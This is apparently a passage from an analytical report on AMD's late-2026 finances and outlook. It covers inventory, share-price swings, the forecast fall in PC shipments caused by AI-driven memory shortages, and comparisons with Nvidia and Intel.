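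### Rising inventory and falling cash flow

AMD's *Form 10-Q* (2026) lists $8.468 billion of inventory in late June, made up of materials, unfinished chips and finished chips. By late September, inventory had risen 36% to about $11.5 billion. AMD said it was mainly preparing for data center sales.

The explanation fits the figures, at least if the fourth-quarter forecast is right. The useful comparison is between inventory and the cost of the products AMD expects to sell next:

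- In June, AMD held 1.4 times the cost of what it went on to sell in the third quarter.
- In September, it held 1.5 times the cost of what it expects to sell in the fourth.

So inventory has grown only slightly faster than expected sales. If customers delayed their orders, AMD would be left with the chips, and accelerators lose value quickly when a new generation comes out every year. AMD had this problem in 2025 with its stock of MI308 accelerators.

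Building up inventory also uses cash. Dina reports that free cash flow, the cash left after running costs and capital spending, fell by almost two thirds. S&P Global had noted in August that AMD's cash generation was falling behind its earnings. That often happens when a company is about to sell much more, and AMD had $13.1 billion in cash and short-term investments in June, so the drop is more a reason to watch orders than a sign of trouble.

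### The share fall of November 5

AMD's shares rose more than 5% in late trading on November 3, after the company released its results, but fell 17% to $404.40 two days later. Based on the number of shares outstanding in July, the fall reduced AMD's market value by about $138 billion.

The semiconductor index lost 12%, and the Nasdaq 100, which tracks large companies on the Nasdaq exchange, lost 6.3%, or $2.3 trillion. *AMD Jumps 8%, Intel and NVIDIA Climb 5% as Chip Stocks Rebound* (Moadel, 2026) called it the worst selloff in chip shares since 2020. Chip investors were already nervous because Intel's shares had dropped more than 30% on October 30 after a weak forecast.

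Press reports attributed the drop in AMD's stock to post-election fears about regulation and data center building. The PC forecast is an unlikely cause, since AMD had published it two days before and the whole chip sector fell. AMD fell more than the semiconductor index, perhaps because so much of its expected revenue depends on new data centers in 2027.

Ehsan explains how regulation could hurt AMD even if its products are good. New rules might slow building permits or the use of AI, and customers such as Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI would then take their Helios racks later. AMD's knowledge of its customers' sites would help it anticipate such a delay but not prevent it.

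Su replied that day that the market can be "short-sighted". She defined the long term as three to five years and beyond, and argued that more computing power makes a company smarter and better at solving problems, so it should invest ahead of demand. Her argument is about whether the spending will eventually pay off, but investors were also worried about next year. Even if AI proves worth the money by 2031, AMD could still miss its 2027 forecast because a permit is delayed or a customer runs short of cash.

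AMD's shares recovered quickly, and were up 8% on the morning of November 6 and at about $585 by November 12. Chip shares rose that week partly because investors thought Jensen Huang's resignation as Nvidia's chief executive would help its competitors. On November 13, AMD fell again, by 8.45% to $535.83, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *AI Hardware Stocks Sold Off Hard on November 13, 2026* (2026).

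Reports disagreed about why chip stocks fell. MarketWatch's *AMD and other chip stocks slide* (2026) cited analysts who thought Nvidia might scale back its role as the "central bank of AI", which would affect the whole sector. The German report *Exportangst* (2026) blamed the prospect of tighter US controls on chip exports to China.

AMD fell almost 8% again on November 19, losing roughly $67 billion in value (Phillips, 2026, *AMD Just Plunged Almost 8%, Lost $67 Billion and Kept Falling*). That implies a closing price near $480, slightly below the $488.78 of November 4, the day before the selloff. Phillips gives three causes: a wider market reversal, investors selling AMD to buy shares in Anthropic, and a report by a short seller, an investor who profits when a share falls. AMD denied the short seller's claim that it had a "China problem" (24/7 Wall St., 2026, *AMD drops 6% on short-seller's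 China claim the company denies*).

None of these reports attributes the price swings to a change in AMD's guidance. AMD usually updates its guidance with its quarterly results, and the next results are due in early 2027.

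## Why AMD expects PC shipments to fall in 2027

AMD is planning for PC shipments to fall by a double-digit percentage in 2027, which Su attributed to higher prices for memory and other components. The boom in AI data centers, AMD's largest business, is helping to shrink the PC market, its second largest. Data centers are buying so much memory that PC makers have to pay far more for the rest, and some people can no longer afford a new PC or would rather wait.

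### What Su's assumption covers

PC shipments can fall while spending on PCs rises, as was already happening in mid-2026. In July, Bonk's *PC shipments just fell for the first time in two years* (2026) reported that PC makers' revenue was still growing. By September, they were earning more from fewer, pricier machines, according to TechSpot's *PC shipments are falling, but manufacturers are making more money* (2026). If shipments fall by 11%, the average price must rise by about 12% to keep total spending level, since 1 ÷ 0.89 ≈ 1.12.

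When PC prices rise, AMD earns more per machine only if it charges more for its chips or buyers move to models with better ones. A PC normally has one main processor whatever its price, and when a laptop costs $100 more because of memory, most of the $100 goes to the memory makers. For a company deciding how many processors to order, the number of PCs is therefore a more useful figure than their price.

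Total PC shipments include machines that never contain AMD chips, such as Apple's Macs. *AMD plans for a weaker PC market in 2027* (Hsiao, 2026) attributes the weakness to component costs, but the same outlet, DIGITIMES, also reported that Apple expected MacBook Neo shipments to double that year. If Apple is right, Macs could offset some of the overall decline, and the part of the market open to AMD would shrink faster than the total.

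A sensible planning assumption can be gloomier than a company's best estimate. Suppose AMD thinks the market could fall by anything from 4% to 16%, with every outcome equally likely, so that its best estimate is 10%. Suppose also that a missed sale costs AMD $30 in profit, while a processor it can't sell costs $60. AMD should keep adding processors to its order until the expected gain from one more equals the expected loss:

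chance of selling it × $30 = chance of not selling it × $60

The two sides are equal when the chance of selling is two thirds. In this example, the market has a two-thirds chance of falling by less than 12%, so AMD should plan for a 12% fall even though it expects 10%. The numbers are invented, but the same reasoning applies whenever unsold chips cost more than missed sales.

The November assumption may include some deliberate caution, but AMD's record in 2026 suggests that the company is also catching up with bad news. Early in the year, Su expected the PC market to be "down a bit" and AMD's own PC business to grow, as TechRadar reported at the time. The market has since done much worse. In August, Su said that prices had "weighed on" consumer demand, but she was still "optimistic" about the client market (Roach, 2026, *AMD doubles data center revenue year over year, but gaming revenue plunged*).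 AMD's public view of PCs thus started out too hopeful and became gloomier as the year went on.

### Why AMD is holding back its own sales

AMD sells processors to PC makers such as Lenovo, which build laptops and ship them to distributors or shops to sell to final buyers. Over several years, AMD's sales (sell-in) have to match sales to final buyers (sell-through), but in a single quarter unsold stock can build up at the PC makers, distributors and shops.

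Suppose AMD sells 100 processors a quarter and buyers take 100 PCs. Sell-through then drops to 90. If AMD keeps selling 100 for two more quarters, 20 surplus processors will be in warehouses and unsold laptops. To clear them in the third quarter, AMD's customers will buy only 70. If AMD had cut its sell-in to 90 straight away, it would have sold the same 270 processors over the three quarters, but its quarterly sales would have fallen by only 10%, in line with demand, instead of 30%.

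Surplus stock also loses value. Shops discount old laptops to make room for new ones, and PC makers then press the chipmaker for lower prices. AMD has a particular reason to avoid a surplus in 2027, because its plans for that year appear to include consumer processors based on its new Zen 6 design, according to TechSpot. Shops still full of older Ryzen machines would be slow to order machines with the new chips.

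AMD's caution contrasts with what PC makers and shops did earlier in the year. Jitesh Ubrani of the research firm IDC said in *PC Market Woes Continue* (2026) that they had "loaded up on inventory" to get ahead of price increases. In the third quarter they worked through that stock and ordered less.

The shipment figures in the news come from research firms, which count the PCs that makers ship, mostly to distributors and shops, so the figures are closer to sell-in than to sell-through. Shipments overstated demand in the first half of 2026 and understated it in the third quarter, so the full-year total is a better guide to demand than either.

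### How AI data centers make PCs more expensive

A PC needs two kinds of memory chip, DRAM and NAND flash. DRAM is the main memory, which holds what the computer is working on and loses it when the power is off. NAND flash stores files permanently and is the main component of an SSD, the usual storage drive. Graphics cards use a faster type of DRAM called GDDR, and the HBM in AI accelerators is made of stacked DRAM chips.

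AI systems use nearly all of these. Their accelerators need HBM, their server processors need large amounts of ordinary DRAM, and the data has to be stored on fast SSDs. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make most of the world's DRAM. They can make the different types in much of the same factory space, so they favor whichever earns the most, currently HBM and server DRAM. A gigabyte of HBM also takes up more silicon than a gigabyte of ordinary DRAM, so a factory that switches to HBM produces less memory in total.

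AI customers had secured about half of the available memory production by December 2026 through long-term agreements and orders, according to an IDC estimate in TechSpot's *PC shipments are headed for their lowest level since 2005* (2026). Makers of PCs, phones, consoles and other devices must compete for the other half. Some data center operators have bought chips before they had the electricity to run them.

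Prices rose very fast as a result. TechSpot reports that the average price of DRAM rose by 47% in the second quarter of 2026 alone, and that of NAND flash by 63%. Samsung then planned to charge 20% more for DRAM in the third quarter, according to an article listed with 第一财经's *IDC：第三季度全球PC出货量同比下降20.1%* (2026), a Chinese report. If the whole market followed Samsung, DRAM that cost $100 at the end of March would have cost $147 at the end of June and $176 at the end of September. Earlier in the year, some memory kits for people who build their own PCs had already reached four times their recent low, according to TechRadar.

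PC makers are responding by charging more, putting less into each machine and dropping their cheapest models, according to 199IT's *IDC：2026年全球PC出货量2.55亿台，同比下降13.9%* (2026). The cheapest models are affected most because their makers earn little on each one and can't absorb the extra cost. Their buyers are also the most likely to delay a purchase when prices rise. A second 199IT report, *IDC&Omdia：2026年Q3全球PC出货量同比下降20.1%至21.2%* (2026), adds that standard memory in a new PC is slipping from 16 GB back to 8 GB. There is even talk of PCs with 4 GB, which would struggle to run Windows 11 well.

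Brecher reports in *Bis zu 30% teurere Smartphones und Laptops* (in German) that laptops could cost up to 30% more in 2027. The average increase will presumably be smaller.

### What dearer memory does to PC sales

A laptop that sold for $800 at the end of March 2026 might have contained 16 GB of DRAM that cost its maker $80 and an SSD with $50 of flash. These three dollar figures are assumptions, but the increases are as reported.

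- In the second quarter, the DRAM goes up by 47%, or $37.60, and the flash by 63%, or $31.50. If the maker passes on exactly that much, the laptop costs $869, which is 8.6% more.
- In the third quarter, the DRAM goes up by another 20%, or $23.50. The laptop now costs about $893, 11.6% more than in March.

The maker could avoid most of this by halving the memory. At the new price, 8 GB of DRAM costs about $71, less than 16 GB cost at the old price. This probably explains why 8 GB machines are coming back.

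How far laptop sales fall depends on how sensitive buyers are to price, measured as the percentage fall in units divided by the percentage rise in price. Phones offer a rough guide because the same shortage affects them. IDC expects the average phone to cost 28.7% more in 2026 and shipments to fall by 14.0%, a sensitivity of about 0.5, according to 快科技's *14年来首次！2027年全球手机出货量跌破10亿部* (2026). For 2027, *New report says your next phone could be up to 30% more* (Gangwar, 2026) gives a price rise of 16.5%, to $682, and a 12.6% fall in shipments, a sensitivity of about 0.75.

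| Rise in the laptop's price | Fall in units at a sensitivity of 0.5 | Fall in units at a sensitivity of 0.75 |
|---|---|---|
| 8.6% (second-quarter increases) | 4.3% | 6.5% |
| 11.6% (with the third-quarter increase) | 5.8% | 8.7% |
| 20% | 10% | 15% |
| 30% (Brecher's upper limit for 2027) | 15% | 22.5% |

On these assumptions, two quarters of rising memory prices would not be enough to cut sales of an $800 laptop by a tenth. Its price would have to rise by 20% if buyers are fairly tolerant of price increases, or by about 13% if they are more sensitive. Both increases are well below the 30% that Brecher mentions, so AMD's planning assumption doesn't require an extreme price rise.

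The effect on cheap PCs is much greater. If a $400 laptop had the same memory and storage, the extra $93 would raise its price by 23%, and sales would fall by 12% to 17%. In practice, many such machines will disappear from the shops.

The phone figures suggest that most of the decline will be in cheap devices. IDC expects shipments of phones under $200 to fall by 353 million, from 533 million in 2025 to about 180 million in 2027, while total phone shipments fall by only 314 million. Shipments of more expensive phones must therefore rise by about 39 million, partly because a phone that used to cost $180 might now cost $220 and move into that group. The two sensitivities are also less reliable because average prices rise when cheap models disappear, even if no remaining phone becomes more expensive, and because a chip shortage can limit shipments even when buyers would have paid.

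### How long the shortage may last

Intel does not expect the memory shortage to improve in 2027, and SK Hynix expects it to last until 2030, according to TechSpot's November report on AMD's results. IDC expects some relief sooner, in the second half of 2028, once SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron and Chinese competitors such as CXMT have expanded production.

Mark Papermaster, AMD's chief technology officer, also told a UBS conference on December 1 that some memory suppliers thought supplies could be tight until 2030, according to IT之家's *AMD预测2027年消费者业务下滑，正好优先保障服务器内存供应* (2026). This may not be independent confirmation, because SK Hynix could be one of the suppliers he meant. Memory makers also benefit when customers expect a long shortage and sign long contracts, although they would be unlikely to spend billions on new factories if they thought the shortage was about to end.

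All of these dates fall after 2027, so the disagreement makes little difference to AMD's assumption for that year, though it matters more to anyone waiting for cheap PCs. Much of the new production in 2028 will go to AI and server customers first because they pay more, and IDC expects PC shipments to grow by only 4% that year.

Even a slump in AI might not bring prices down quickly. *Think PC prices are bad now?* (Hunt, 2026) reports that IDC's analysts don't expect PC sales to rebound if AI cools off. Multi-year agreements are a likely reason, since they commit factories to customers even if those customers' plans change.

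Technology may reduce the pressure a little. Papermaster said the industry was learning to use memory more efficiently, and AMD has bought MEXT, whose software lets servers keep some data in flash instead of DRAM. But flash is also scarce, and replacing DRAM with it helps only while flash remains much cheaper per gigabyte.

### PC shipments in 2026 and the forecasts for 2027

IDC published its newest forecast on December 2, a month after Su's remark.

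| Period | PC shipments | Change from a year earlier |
|---|---|---|
| Second quarter of 2026 | about 69 million | −3.8% |
| Third quarter of 2026 | 62.7 million | −20.1% |
| All of 2026 (forecast) | 255 million | −13.9% |
| All of 2027 (forecast) | 227 million | −11.2% |
| All of 2028 (forecast) | about 236 million | +4.0% |

The total forecast for 2027 would be the lowest since 2005 and about 23% below the roughly 296 million PCs shipped in 2025. IDC had previously expected a fall of 11.3% in 2026, so it has become more pessimistic over the same months as AMD.

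PC shipments fell in the second quarter of 2026 after growing for nine quarters in a row, according to Telecompaper's *PC shipments fall in Q2 after two-year growth*. The next quarter's fall was the worst that IDC has recorded for a third quarter, and the three biggest makers, Lenovo, HP and Dell, each shipped over 20% fewer PCs than a year before (Slashdot's *Q3 2026 Was Historically Bad For PC Shipments* (2026) quotes the figures from PCMag).

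Other firms found similar declines. The research firm Omdia put the third-quarter fall at 21.2%, according to 199IT. In October, Gartner, another research firm, reported a drop of nearly a quarter (Kobie, *Gartner*, 2026). EconoTimes' *Global PC Shipments Fall 21% as Lenovo Keeps Its Q3 Market Lead* (2026) gives a total of 57 million PCs, almost 6 million fewer than IDC's, but nearly the same percentage fall. The firms evidently count somewhat different sets of machines, so their percentages are safer to compare than their totals.

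IDC's figures also imply that PC shipments will fall by at least 28% in the last quarter of 2026, to 57 million or fewer, assuming that makers shipped about 80 million in the same quarter of 2025. If 2026 ends at 255 million, the first and fourth quarters together come to about 123 million, compared with 146 million in 2025. Shipments were still growing in the first quarter, so the fourth has to account for the entire shortfall of 23 million.

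Four quarters at 57 million would come to 228 million, almost exactly IDC's forecast for 2027. Shipments could therefore fall by a double-digit percentage in 2027 even if the market stays about where it was at the end of 2026, because the first half of 2026 was so strong. This calculation is rough, since it mixes IDC's preliminary quarterly counts with its annual forecast and ignores the usual seasonal pattern. But most of the decline will probably have happened before 2027 begins, so AMD's assumption looks less dramatic than the headlines about PC sales "plummeting" next year.

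### Other reasons for the fall

Microsoft ended regular support for Windows 10 in October 2025, and many people and companies bought new PCs around or before that date. Some would otherwise have bought them in 2026 or 2027. The rush must have made year-over-year growth harder to achieve in late 2026, because it included the third quarter of 2025, when about 78 million PCs shipped.

The Windows deadline is a weaker explanation for the decline as a whole. Shipments were still growing in the first quarter of 2026, months after the deadline, although stockpiling could have hidden a drop in demand. IDC attributed the third-quarter fall mainly to the earlier stockpiling, limited supply and high prices, which it traced to the building of AI data centers. The deadline also does less to explain a further fall in 2027, because shipments will then be compared with those of 2026, when most of the rush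 was already over. It may still reduce demand a little, because someone with a two-year-old PC has no pressing need for another.

Stockpiling also moved shipments forward, but only from the second half of 2026 into the first, which changes the quarterly figures but not the annual total. It would lower the 2027 total only if shops were still holding a lot of unsold PCs at the end of 2026. Ubrani said in October that shops were worried about having too many PCs, which could lead to some discounts, though he expected prices to stay well above those of a year earlier.

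The economy's effect is harder to judge. IDC said in October that conditions had worsened since the previous quarter and could reduce demand into 2027. A weak economy would hurt PC sales even if memory prices stopped rising. Memory is still the best single explanation because it accounts for the higher prices and the limited supply. It also fits the drop in phone shipments, which are falling by about as much even though phones had no Windows deadline.

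### Whether AMD can do better than the market

Su expects AMD to outperform the shrinking market, which is plausible given its recent results. AMD's client revenue grew by 7% in the third quarter while PC shipments fell by a fifth. TechSpot reports that the growth came mainly from Ryzen chips for laptops and mini PCs. Desktop processors and graphics cards, whose buyers often have to pay for memory separately, did not contribute.

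Desktop processor shipments fell 20% in one recent quarter, but AMD's share of them reached a record, according to Tom's Hardware's *Desktop CPU shipments crater 20% amid high component costs*. Su said early in 2026 that AMD had been concentrating on business customers and the expensive end of the market. Those buyers are the least likely to be put off by higher prices.

AMD could outperform a falling PC market and still sell fewer processors. If it supplied 30% of the processors in new PCs and the market shrank by 11.2%, it would need a 33.8% share (30 ÷ 0.888) to sell as many as before. With a 32% share, it would outperform the market but sell about 5% fewer.

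Papermaster's remarks in December suggest that AMD expects something like this. According to IT之家, he said that the memory shortage would cause declines across nearly all client product lines in 2027, and that AMD expected lower revenue as well as fewer shipments. He went further than Su, who in November gave a figure only for the market. The Chinese translation of his remarks is a little unclear because it describes the fall in revenue as sequential, which normally means from one quarter to the next, but IT之家 understood him to mean AMD's own client business.

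He then said of the decline, "that's going to free up more memory for server", according to the English quotation in the headline of GamesRadar+'s *AMD chief suggests it's good fewer people can afford RAM*. AMD sells most of its Ryzen and EPYC processors without memory, which PC and server makers buy themselves, so it can't simply move DRAM from laptops to servers. The shift Papermaster describes would happen mostly through the memory makers, who can supply more memory for servers when PC makers order less. AMD would then sell more EPYC processors to go with that memory.

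In this account, the shortage reduces PC sales first and servers benefit afterwards. Papermaster did not say that AMD would cut PC production to supply servers, and he said it remained committed to the client business. Still, his remark shows that AMD has less to lose from a weak PC market than it once had. In the earlier example, a missed PC sale cost AMD $30. If the memory for that PC goes to a server with an EPYC processor, AMD loses less or may even gain, which makes a cautious plan for PCs easier to justify.

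### What figure would prove the assumption right

If PC shipments come to 255 million in 2026, a 10% fall would bring them to 229.5 million in 2027. AMD's assumption would prove correct by IDC's count only if shipments were below that figure. IDC forecasts 227 million, which is only 2.5 million below it.

That is a very small margin. IDC's forecast for 2027 is only 1.2 percentage points past 10%, and IDC revised its figure for the fall in the second quarter of 2026 by almost as much, from 4.9% to 3.8%. The threshold also depends on the final figure for 2026. If makers ship 250 million PCs that year, they would have to ship fewer than 225 million in 2027. AMD hasn't said whose count it uses, so a fall of about 10% could prove it right according to IDC and wrong according to Gartner.

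A fall of 8% or 9% would hardly count against AMD, because Su was describing a cautious plan. Level or rising shipments would count against it, and would probably also mean that AMD had ordered too few PC chips. A 20% drop would qualify as "double-digit" but would be far worse than most people would have taken the phrase to mean.

Shipments in the first half of 2027 are likely to fall by well over 10% from a year earlier even if demand is steady, because shops were stocking up then. The third quarter will be a fairer test, since the 62.7 million PCs shipped a year earlier already reflected high prices and overstocked shops. Another 10% fall would bring shipments to about 56 million. If that happened while memory was getting cheaper, AMD would have predicted the size of the decline correctly but misjudged its cause.

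## How Nvidia and Intel have ranked data centers and PCs

AMD's two main rivals, Nvidia and Intel, sell chips for the same PCs and face the same memory shortage. Nvidia gets a much larger share of its revenue from data centers than AMD does, and Intel gets a smaller share. Comparing the three companies gives some idea of what happens to PC buyers as a chipmaker's data center business grows.

### Nvidia's revenue outside data centers

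Gamers know Nvidia for its GeForce graphics chips, which compete with AMD's Radeon. Most of Nvidia's revenue now comes from AI accelerators and the systems that contain them. In the quarter that ended on October 25, 2026, Data Center brought in $107.6 billion of Nvidia's $115.8 billion in revenue, or about 93% (Blackwood, 2026, *Nvidia third-quarter revenue doubles to $115.8 billion*). A year earlier, the share was 90%.

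Nvidia's other $8.2 billion in revenue, from outside data centers, is more than twice the $3.7 billion that AMD earned from client and gaming together. But it is small by Nvidia's standards, since the company's total revenue rose by more than twice as much, $19.6 billion, in a single quarter.

### Why Nvidia stopped reporting gaming revenue

Until early 2026, Nvidia published separate revenue figures for Data Center, Gaming, Professional Visualization (graphics for workstations), Auto, and a small remainder. On May 20, it replaced these with two categories, Data Center and Edge Computing. Edge Computing includes PCs, game consoles, workstations, robots, cars and mobile network equipment. Our World in Data's *NVIDIA's quarterly revenue by market segment* (2026) compared eight quarters that Nvidia had published in both formats and confirmed that Edge Computing is the sum of the four old categories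 other than Data Center.

Nvidia (2026) said the new framework "better reflects its current and future growth drivers". It also began splitting Data Center revenue between the largest cloud and internet companies and everyone else, so investors now get more detail about the larger business and less about the smaller one. That is reasonable given the difference in size, but gaming was the largest of the four categories that Nvidia merged, and Nvidia had previously published figures for even the smaller ones.

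Some critics suspected another motive. Overclock3D's *Nvidia no longer reports its “gaming” revenue separately in its financials* guessed that expensive memory was about to reduce gaming revenue and that the wider category would hide the drop. PCGamesN's *Nvidia is so dominated by AI* took the change as a sign that Nvidia no longer considered gaming GPUs a separate business. However, TweakTown's *NVIDIA's latest financial report removes Gaming as a segment* argued that Nvidia writes these reports for investors and that the new label implied no change in the GeForce division.

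Overclock3D's guess is partly testable. In the third quarter of the previous year, gaming revenue was $4.3 billion, according to TweakTown's *NVIDIA's GeForce RTX and RTX AI PC revenue hits $4.3 billion*. Everything outside data centers came to about $5.8 billion, which leaves $1.5 billion for workstations, cars and the rest. The total has since grown by 42% to $8.2 billion. What the other businesses must have earned depends on what happened to gaming:

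| If gaming revenue | Gaming now | Everything else in Edge Computing | Growth of everything else |
|---|---|---|---|
| fell by 20% | $3.4 billion | $4.8 billion | 3.2 times |
| stayed level | $4.3 billion | $3.9 billion | 2.6 times |
| grew by 42% | $6.1 billion | $2.1 billion | 1.4 times |

If gaming revenue fell, the other businesses must have at least nearly tripled. That would be remarkable but is possible, because professionals are buying a lot of workstation cards to run AI models. Digital Citizen's *NVIDIA moves gaming revenue into new Edge Computing segment* attributes Edge Computing's first-quarter growth mainly to workstation demand and reports that memory and system prices had slowed consumer demand. Gaming revenue could also have held up if Nvidia sold fewer chips at higher prices.

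Nvidia disclosed even less in its next report, in August. The company left out GeForce RTX and any indication of how gaming was doing, according to Andreadis (2026) in *NVIDIA's Q2 2027 financial report doesn't mention GeForce RTX or Gaming*.

### GeForce supply, prices and new models in 2026

In late November, TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA Cuts RTX 50-Series Supply as RTX 60-Series Faces Possible Delay* relayed a report that Nvidia would send card makers 20% to 30% fewer gaming chips from November through January. The RTX 50 series is Nvidia's current generation of GeForce cards. Nvidia had reportedly already cut supply by 15% to 20% in January 2026. If the second cut came on top of the first and supply didn't otherwise change, card makers would now be getting 56% (0.80 × 0.70) to 68% (0.85 × 0.80) of what they got before January 2026.

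The evidence for the latest cut is weak. It comes from a post on Board Channels, a Chinese distribution forum, and concerns only China. Faisal (2026) notes in *Nvidia Reportedly Cuts Gaming GPU Supply by Up to 30%* that Nvidia has not confirmed it. But card makers have also been steering distributors toward the RTX 3050 and RTX 3060, which are two generations old, and they would have little reason to do that if they had plenty of new cards.

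Graphics card prices have risen too. Leong (2026) reported on November 4, in *GeForce RTX 50 GPUs Tipped For Big Price Hikes This Month*, that RTX 50 cards were likely to go up by as much as $500 over their official prices, after AMD raised its own. That month the card maker Colorful charged Chinese distributors about $420 more for an RTX 5080, according to Faisal.

The RTX 5090, Nvidia's best gaming card, was selling for over $4,000 when PCGamesN wrote about the reporting change. By December 1, Faisal had found one American listing above $6,200, more than three times the official price. A single listing is weak evidence of what people pay. WinFuture's *Langsamer Tod der RTX-50-Serie* (2026) noted that GeForce prices had eased slightly before the latest reported cut.

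Gamers may also have a long wait for new cards. TechPowerUp cites a report in Taiwan's Commercial Times that Nvidia had aimed to start mass-producing the RTX 60 series by the end of 2027 but might miss that date. TechRadar's *Nvidia RTX 5080 Super rumor suggests it's now delayed* describes a rumored delay to a card that Nvidia hasn't announced.

Nvidia's 2026 releases for gamers were largely software. DLSS 4.5 can add AI-generated frames between the ones a graphics card draws, which makes motion look smoother. Nvidia also previewed DLSS 5, which it called its most significant graphics breakthrough since 2018. Software like this improves cards people already own, and Nvidia can supply it without using wafers or memory.

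Nvidia has also moved further into PCs. Mujtaba, writing for Wccftech, linked to a hands-on test of the first laptops and desktops with Nvidia's RTX Spark chips, from makers including Asus and Dell. Starting to sell a new kind of PC chip suggests that Nvidia is not leaving the PC market, though RTX Spark does little for someone who wants an affordable graphics card.

### Whether Nvidia chose data centers over gamers

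If wafers are the bottleneck, Nvidia is making data center chips with silicon that could have gone into GeForce cards. TechPowerUp reported that buyers of some Nvidia AI systems were waiting 26 to 40 weeks for delivery, and that industry sources expected the wafers from the GeForce cut to go to data center chips. Nvidia is also buying all the supply it can get. Its supply commitments rose from $279 billion to $390 billion, according to secwatch.observer's summary of the company's filing, *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026).

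If memory is the bottleneck, the cut has a different explanation. Card makers can't use a GeForce chip without GDDR memory, so Nvidia could move the wafers to data center chips without reducing the number of finished cards. Even the return of the RTX 3050 and 3060 fits both explanations, because those cards use an older type of memory and an older manufacturing process.

Both shortages probably play a part, but Nvidia's incentives all favor data centers. Even if it lost a quarter of its Edge Computing revenue, its total revenue would fall by less than 2%.

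### Intel's factories and the demand for server chips

Intel's Core processors compete with AMD's Ryzen in PCs, and its Xeon processors compete with AMD's EPYC in servers. Unlike AMD and Nvidia, Intel runs its own factories, so its managers can decide directly what a production line makes next.

Chipmakers can't always switch production from one chip to another. Engineers design each chip for a particular manufacturing process, so a PC chip and a server chip compete for the same machines only if they use the same process.

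Intel's chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, left little doubt about the ranking in October 2026. He said that Intel's "immediate priority is to unlock additional supply" of Xeon, according to Martin (2026), in *Intel Hits 15-Year Data Center Growth Record But Falls Short*. On the earnings call, Tan was "disappointed" that Intel had been unable to meet demand. Martin (2026), in *Intel’s CEO Is ‘Disappointed’ It Couldn’t Meet ‘Strong’ CPU Demand*, lists the three obstacles that Tan gave:

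- Intel's factories were not yet getting enough good chips, quickly enough, from the process called Intel 3.
- The whole industry was short of the substrates that Intel needs to package its newest Xeons.
- An explosion in October killed two workers at an Intel factory in Israel and shut it down, which would reduce shipments of older server chips in the fourth quarter.

Taking wafers from PC chips would not provide more substrates and might not help much with Intel 3. It could help most with the older server chips, which use Intel's 10-nanometer process, because Intel has also made many Core processors on it. In the remarks Martin quotes, Tan talked about adding capacity, partly with money Intel had raised by selling new shares, but didn't say that Intel was moving capacity from PCs to servers.

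Intel may not have to turn many PC customers away in any case. Tan said PC makers had begun to warn of a slowdown because of memory prices and were cutting their stocks of unsold machines. Intel expects its client revenue to fall by 20% between the third and fourth quarters and the slowdown to last through at least the first half of 2027. Tan blamed weak demand, so the forecast isn't evidence that server chips are crowding out PC chips.

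Intel has still been selling plenty of desktop processors. Tom's Hardware's *Intel reclaims overall CPU market share for the first time since 2025* attributes Intel's recovery to "massive desktop gains", which more than offset AMD's record growth in servers and laptops. These gains presumably came in a different quarter from AMD's record share of desktop processors. They are hard to reconcile with the idea that Intel is leaving PC buyers short of chips to serve data centers, though Intel could gain share and still leave some orders unfilled if AMD were also short of chips.

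Even so, Intel's revenue is shifting toward data centers. In the third quarter, Data Center and AI grew by 78% to $7.3 billion while the client group shrank by 5% to $8.1 billion, according to *Intel’s Q3’26 financial results* (Blackwood, 2026). Intel has forecast total revenue of $15 billion to $16 billion for the fourth quarter. If client revenue falls by another 20%, to about $6.5 billion, and the remaining businesses again bring in about $1.1 billion, Data Center and AI will make $7.4 billion to $8.4 billion and overtake the client group. Intel would then be "data center first" by size, at least for a quarter, mainly because of the slump in PCs.

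### AMD's revenue forecast passes Intel's

AMD's forecast of about $17 billion for the fourth quarter would put its revenue above Intel's for the first time, according to Tom's Hardware's *AMD expects to outsell Intel in Q4 for the first time*. In the third quarter, Intel's revenue was still $3.1 billion higher than AMD's. If both companies hit the middle of their forecasts, AMD's fourth-quarter revenue will be $1.5 billion higher than Intel's.

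AMD's forecast growth would come from servers and accelerators. Su's target for data centers would add about $4.3 billion in one quarter, more than the total increase of $3.6 billion AMD forecasts. In PCs, Intel remains larger, with client revenue 2.7 times AMD's in the third quarter.

### The three companies side by side

| | AMD | Nvidia | Intel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data center share of revenue, latest quarter | 64% | 93% | 44% |
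| Data center share a year earlier | 47% | 90% | 30% |
| Data center growth over the year | 97% | 110% | 78% |
| PC and gaming figures | Separate revenue for client and for gaming, one combined profit | Only Edge Computing revenue, $8.2 billion | Client group revenue, $8.1 billion, with no gaming figure |
| Fall in total revenue if that business shrank by a quarter | 7% | under 2% | 12% |
| Consumer products in 2026 | Ryzen 7 9850X3D, Radeon RX 9050 | DLSS 4.5, RTX Spark PCs | Core Series 3 |
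| Who makes the chips | Mainly TSMC | Mainly TSMC | Intel's own factories, with some outside help |

AMD discloses more about gaming than either rival, even when the figures are embarrassing. *游戏玩家无人在意！AMD游戏收入暴跌31% NV早不再单列* (黑白, 2026) reported in August that AMD's gaming revenue fell 31% in the second quarter. It added that outsiders can no longer tell how much Nvidia earns from gaming. Intel's PC figure covers more than PCs, since its client group is called Client Computing and Physical AI.

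Nvidia, Intel and AMD all still sell to PC buyers, even though data centers make up 93% of Nvidia's revenue. AMD seems unlikely to leave the PC market entirely when Nvidia hasn't, because AMD depends far more on PCs and consoles. Nvidia's example suggests that milder neglect would mean fewer graphics cards, higher prices and longer gaps between generations. AMD would lose more than Nvidia by treating its PC customers this way, but less than Intel would.

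Nvidia is a better comparison for AMD's Radeon graphics cards than for its Ryzen processors. A graphics card comes with its own memory, so the DRAM shortage directly limits how many cards a company can sell and raises their cost. AMD needs no DRAM to make a Ryzen processor, so the shortage affects Ryzen mainly by weakening demand.

Nvidia and AMD also face different competition. TweakTown calls Nvidia the clear leader in PC gaming, and AMD has no Radeon as fast as Nvidia's RTX 5090. If AMD held back Ryzen chips, PC makers could turn to Intel, which has just shown it can win back desktop buyers. Sales of AMD's console chips depend on how many Sony and Microsoft order, regardless of what AMD would prefer to make.

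Three companies are too few to separate the effect of a large data center business from that of the memory shortage. Both grew with the AI boom, and both would make graphics cards scarcer. A better test will come when memory is plentiful again. If GeForce cards stay scarce then while Nvidia's data center customers get their orders on time, the memory shortage won't fully explain why.

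## Whether AMD is abandoning gamers

Gamers also worried in 2024 that AMD was abandoning them, after Su called it a "data center first" company at an investor conference. AMD released a new generation of Radeon cards the following spring, and its gaming revenue rose steeply. The worry has more basis this time, because gaming revenue is falling and graphics cards sell for well above their official prices. But the memory shortage and the age of the current consoles explain much of what gamers blame on AMD's priorities.

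### What gamers wrote

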